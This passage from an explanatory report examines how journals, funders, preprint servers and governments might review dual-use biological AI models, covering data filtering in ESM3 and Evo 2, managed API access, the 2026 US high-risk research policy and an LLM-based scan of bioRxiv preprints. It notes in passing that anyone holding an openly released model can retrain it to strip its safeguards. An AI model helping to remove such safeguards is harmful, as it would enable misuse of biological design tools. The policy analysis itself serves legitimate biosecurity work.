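Science published another protein model, ESM3, in 2025. Its developer, the startup EvolutionaryScale, tried to make the model safer by leaving millions of viral sequences, including some from select agents, out of its training data and by filtering out keywords related to pathogens. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale told the workshop that the model remained largely as useful as before but became worse at some tasks involving viruses. He acknowledged that this made it less valuable to researchers who study viruses or develop vaccines.

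EvolutionaryScale also asked outside experts to assess the risks and benefits. According to Sofroniew, they agreed fairly easily, unlike the reviewers Diggans described, perhaps partly because the company told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks and not on imagined ones. Reviewers who follow that instruction have less to argue about, but they could miss a danger that seems remote today.

The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all the main branches of life, made a similar choice. They left out viruses that can infect human cells, which made its predictions about human viruses worse, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads* (July 2026).

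Filtering the data is convenient for a journal because the model's users don't have to apply to a committee, and other scientists can test the model that the paper describes. But the developers make the important decision, what to filter out, before the editors see a manuscript. It may also be possible to restore what was removed. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, point out that a skilled person with a complete model and enough computing power can train it further, remove its built-in safeguards and pass it on. The developer can't take the model back after an open release.

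### What managed access can protect

Carter and Butchello propose sorting biological AI tools into four risk levels and fully releasing only the lowest-risk tools to everyone. For riskier tools, they suggest developers keep the model on their own computers and let people send it requests through an application programming interface (API). The developer can then monitor how people use the model and keep its safeguards in place. Because this is safer than sharing the weights, the developer can also admit more people with fewer checks.

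They also distinguish between a model's code, its training data and its weights. The code alone may be enough to judge what the developers have contributed, while the weights give users the model's full abilities. An editor could therefore insist that reviewers see the code without requiring the authors to publish the weights. Dunbrack could then have examined the code when he reviewed AlphaFold 3, though this wouldn't have settled every complaint about the paper.

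Any such restriction has drawbacks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told the workshop that scientists know too little about the H5N1 virus now circulating in birds and cows partly because it has been so hard to study. Vinson was concerned about fairness and suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules. If a check relies on having a well-known employer, a capable researcher at a little-known institute will find it harder to pass than someone at Microsoft or Johns Hopkins will.

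Journals can impose conditions only on people who want to publish in them. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that many developers of biological AI tools "don't care about publications" and post their models online. He favored openness by default, with controlled access only for very specific needs.

AI may also make it easier to rebuild what authors withhold. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to see whether AI coding agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited public information. AISI expects agents to get better at this, which could undermine the protection of keeping a tool closed.

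The tiers in the IBBIS scheme depend on how much work the restricted files would save someone with bad intentions. If an AI agent could do that work in an afternoon, there would be less reason to restrict the code, and editors would have to worry more about what the published paper explains.

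## Should journals, funders or preprint servers do the review?

By the time an editor sees a paper, the researchers have finished the work and may already have posted it online. Many people in publishing would therefore like to see upstream review, which is dual-use review by a funder, an institution or the researchers themselves before a paper reaches a journal. But people disagree about who should do it, and several of the obvious candidates doubt that they are able to.

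In April 2025, a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation drew 250 participants from government, industry, universities, nonprofits, philanthropy and publishing, according to the National Academies. On September 30 of that year, the World Health Organization met with major journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher.

Neither meeting set binding rules. The National Academies published a summary of what participants said and suggested, and WHO published a ten-page summary that calls for journals to assess risks in more similar ways and for researchers to learn more about misuse. In *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), WHO acknowledges that there is still no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, and that publishers' voluntary checks are inconsistent. Two journals can therefore reach opposite decisions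 on the same paper without either breaking a rule.

### The case for starting earlier

Michael Imperiale told the April workshop that the publication stage is "way too late" to stop dangerous work. He worried that authors rejected by one journal will keep submitting to others until one accepts the paper. He wanted researchers to learn to recognize security concerns before they begin a project. The MegaSyn case supports his view, because the company had generated its molecules long before any editor could object.

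Valda Vinson of Science called journals the last step in the process and wanted risk assessment and access controls to come before submission. According to the National Academies, she suggested that funders could require guidance on different levels of risk, and that preprint servers could decide whether a submission needs a closer look. Data repositories could control access, but might need money for the extra security. Editors have an obvious interest in giving this work to someone else, but Vinson's argument is hard to dismiss as an excuse because Science took a lot of trouble over the DNA-screening paper.

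Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press argued for a larger role for journals, saying they can and should be gatekeepers of information that should not spread widely. But he wanted funders and researchers to discuss the risks first, while the research plan could still be changed.

These positions differ less than they seem to. A funder can change an experiment, while an editor can usually change only the paper. But a project that looks harmless in a grant application may produce an alarming result, and the editor may be the first outsider to see it. Imperiale favored a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which several imperfect checks each catch some of what the others miss. On that view, earlier review would add to the journal's check, not replace it.

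### Who could do it well?

Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory cautioned that government funders may lack the motivation or expertise to write good rules on their own, and would turn to research institutions for advice. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds research and builds biological AI models, thought the people building a model could judge its risks better than funders could. He said his organization was new to the field and had struggled to find guidance on what to release.

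Imperiale agreed that researchers know their work best, but said they are optimistic about it and often miss the dangers. He had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined the federal biosecurity board. If an experienced virologist had not heard of the treaty, a machine-learning specialist who moves into biology may know even less about biosecurity.

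Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, didn't think researchers should have to create and run a tiered-access system. She pointed to networks at several US universities that help researchers decide which data to share, long before they submit a paper. Dryad's staff check every submission for sensitive data, and if they decide not to publish something, they refer the authors to repositories with tighter controls.

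Universities are closer to the work than funders and more independent than the authors, so they may be a reasonable compromise, but they would need expertise that even specialized institutions lack. Livermore has been extending its reviews of hazardous experiments to computational research, and Brase said "we definitely do not have the tools that we need" to make consistent decisions about releasing data and models. Many universities would probably find these decisions even harder.

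Workshop participants also discussed asking researchers to register in silico projects in advance, with a risk assessment even for the safest ones. Gibson suggested that researchers could get academic credit for this. It was unclear who would run the register, or how it could include people who work outside institutions. The register would also create a lot of paperwork about harmless projects.

Another suggestion, a standing advisory group for difficult cases, seems more promising. Editors, universities and funders could all consult the same experts, who would see enough cases to gain experience. The group would also partly solve the problem James Diggans described with the DNA-screening work, where the most cautious reviewers had outsized influence. A standing group might still be too cautious or too relaxed, but authors would know what to expect from it.

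### What the US government requires

Researchers need funders' money, which gives funders one big advantage over journals. The US government has used that leverage over laboratory work but has been reluctant to use it over computational work.

In May 2024 the government announced a policy on DURC and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which are microbes altered in ways that could help them cause a pandemic. It offered only voluntary guidance for purely computational work. The government "quickly rescinded" the policy, according to Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff interpreted it. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a new approach, but the replacement took more than a year.

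The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Work with a biological agent is in this category if it carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily, and could seriously harm society. If a project might fall into this category, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it.

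Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals are of this kind, and the independent body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. Scientists who fail to recognize and report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. An editor has no comparable power over an author who wrongly answers no.

The policy also replaces the old list of particular pathogens with criteria based on what the research might lead to, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026). That should suit AI better, since a newly designed organism is not on any list. But the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even for designing "novel forms of biological agents", unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a security concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans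 to make or modify the agent.

One reason to draw the line there is that a design on a computer can't infect anyone. But by the time someone proposes to make the agent, the model that designed it may be freely available. The university group in the earlier example could still publish its protein-design model without a federal review.

The White House science office will convene a group to follow developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) described the group as an oversight body that will review how people use the technology. The policy says only that the group will "monitor advancements", a much weaker commitment.

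The policy says journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and suggests that editors could examine such papers more strictly than usual. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took and say whether their institution reviewed the work. This would give editors the results of an earlier review, but only for the laboratory research that their policies already handle best. The change of terms may also cause confusion, since PLOS was still asking authors about DURC in November 2026.

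*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), is also inconsistent about the deadline for agencies to publish their detailed rules. It gives them 120 days, which would be in November 2026, but its introduction allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027. Projects that NIH has already identified as potentially dangerous stay paused until the rules and the review body are in place.

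NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy in a Wall Street Journal opinion article. Nextgov quotes his argument that some research is too risky to pursue and that responsibility for assessing it should fall on researchers, institutions and funders, a list that omits journals.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's definition of restricted research is so broad that it would make the country worse at dealing with outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society reviews papers for misuse more carefully than most publishers do, so its objection suggests that one can support review and still think this policy goes too far.

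### Developers who need neither grants nor journals

Universities that take federal life-science money must look for dangerous gain-of-function research in all their projects, including privately funded ones. The policy only "strongly" encourages similar oversight at institutions that take none, and it leaves further rules on private funding to a working group. A company that takes no federal life-science money and pays for its own AI model can therefore avoid a funder's review, and it can avoid a journal's review by posting the model on its website. Anthony Gitter told the workshop that many developers already do this. Participants also noted that industry researchers have little incentive to publish in journals.

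The Bio Funders Compact is meant to cover some of this funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative launched it in 2024 with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio. It encourages governments, foundations and venture capitalists to review biosafety and biosecurity before they pay for research. According to the National Academies, Jaime Yassif said the founders were paying increasing attention to AI and in silico work. She thought reviews before funding could catch risks that existing rules miss, especially outside the United States.

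But the compact is voluntary, so it will appeal most to funders who already worry about misuse. Yassif also said that managed access would work only if journals' policies were aligned with it. Otherwise a funder might tell a researcher to restrict data that a journal requires them to publish.

In 2024 Doni Bloomfield and colleagues called for governments to "pass legislation and set mandatory rules" to prevent advanced biological models from helping to cause large-scale harm such as a pandemic. ScienceBlog reported that their recommendations included safe proxy tests for dangerous abilities and oversight of the release of model weights. They wanted the rules to cover only advanced, high-risk models, so that most researchers could carry on as before. Unlike a funder's or journal's policy, such a law could apply to a company that never seeks a grant or submits a paper.

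Another option is to restrict the data that such models learn from. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield and colleagues, Science, February 2026) proposes that governments, funders and other organizations limit access to a narrow set of pathogen data that pose particular risks of misuse with AI. Almost all other biological data would stay open, and governments would regularly reassess the restrictions.

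Restricting access to pathogen data has an advantage over reviewing papers, because a developer who ignores journals still needs data. It would also make editors' work somewhat easier, because they could follow an agreed rule about what to restrict. But it can't do much about pathogen data that people have already downloaded, and some scientists who study dangerous diseases would have to apply for data they can now get freely.

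DNA order screening would apply no matter how a design became public. In June 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other executives and scientists signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make such screening mandatory, Nextgov reported. Screening would help with designs that someone has to order as DNA, but not with toxic chemicals like those in the MegaSyn study. The paper in Science also showed that the screening software needs regular updates.

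### What a journal can't take back

Academic authors can also get around a strict journal by posting preprints, often without meaning to. A biologist may post a paper to share it quickly and submit it to a journal the same week. If the editor asks the author to remove a detail, anyone who saved the preprint still has it. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* warned that preprints skip a late chance for dual-use oversight, and WHO's meeting report treats alternative ways to publish as a vulnerability.

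The preprint of the DNA-screening paper left out the most sensitive material, so Science could still arrange managed access to it. If everything had been posted, the editors would have had little left to protect.

The preprint servers bioRxiv, for biology, and medRxiv, for medicine, screen submissions for potentially dangerous material. Sever told the workshop that papers that appear riskier get more review, much as they do at the American Society for Microbiology. But he described preprint servers' overall evaluation as much looser than clinical journals', and said the servers need more resources and a reliable way to tell which papers deserve concern.

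Preprint servers could hold a worrying paper while experts look at it. This would delay a few authors, and some would post the paper elsewhere. But it would let someone talk to the authors before the information was public, which journals often can't do. Whether this is practical depends on how many papers would need to be held.

### A scan of bioRxiv

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a first estimate in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms, and kept the 2,361 preprints (4.5%) that matched. They then had a language model, GPT-4.1, score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. Nine criteria concerned DURC and three concerned pathogens with pandemic potential. The researchers devised the other five to cover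 details such as how to produce an agent.

The model scored each preprint three times, and the researchers flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3. They flagged 232 papers, or 23.2%, including 114 on DURC criteria and 142 on the pandemic criteria, with some flagged on both.

The "nearly a quarter" figure applies only to papers that the keyword search had already selected, not to biology preprints in general. If the 1,000 papers are typical of all 2,361 that the search selected, the model would flag about 550, or about 1% of the full set of preprints. That is roughly five papers a week over the two years. A small team of experts could probably read that many, so the workload alone is not a strong argument against screening preprints.

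A flag is also weak evidence of danger. One flagged preprint was about how bat coronaviruses spread to new species, and such research is useful for preventing pandemics. The researchers looked only at titles and abstracts, which usually leave out the practical details needed to misuse the work. Human experts did not check the results on a large scale, so nobody knows how many of the 232 papers would worry a specialist.

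The scores were not very consistent either. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement between the three runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the criterion, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. The choice of model mattered even more. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the keyword-selected papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so it would probably have flagged far fewer of them.

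As a control, the researchers also scored 500 bioRxiv preprints that the keyword search had not selected. These averaged just 0.02, which suggests that the model doesn't flag ordinary biology papers at random. This result is weaker evidence that the search catches everything important, because the keywords and most of the criteria come from official lists and policies that focus on known pathogens and laboratory experiments. A paper that is dangerous in some other way could get a low score at both stages.

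The system is most likely to miss general AI design tools. A preprint about a new protein-design tool may not name any pathogen, and the keyword search would then discard it before the language model could assess it, even if the tool could help redesign many toxins. The system might still flag a routine study of a listed virus.

The researchers suggest that preprint servers let authors tick a box to declare possible DURC, and that journals keep abstracts open but limit detailed methods to readers whose identity they have checked. They also want grant applications for high-consequence research to include a short self-assessment. The box would be easy to add, but if it covered only official categories, it would have the same weakness as journals' existing forms. For AI papers, server staff would learn more by asking whether the authors are releasing a model that can design biological agents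 or toxins, and whether anyone outside the team has tested what it can do.
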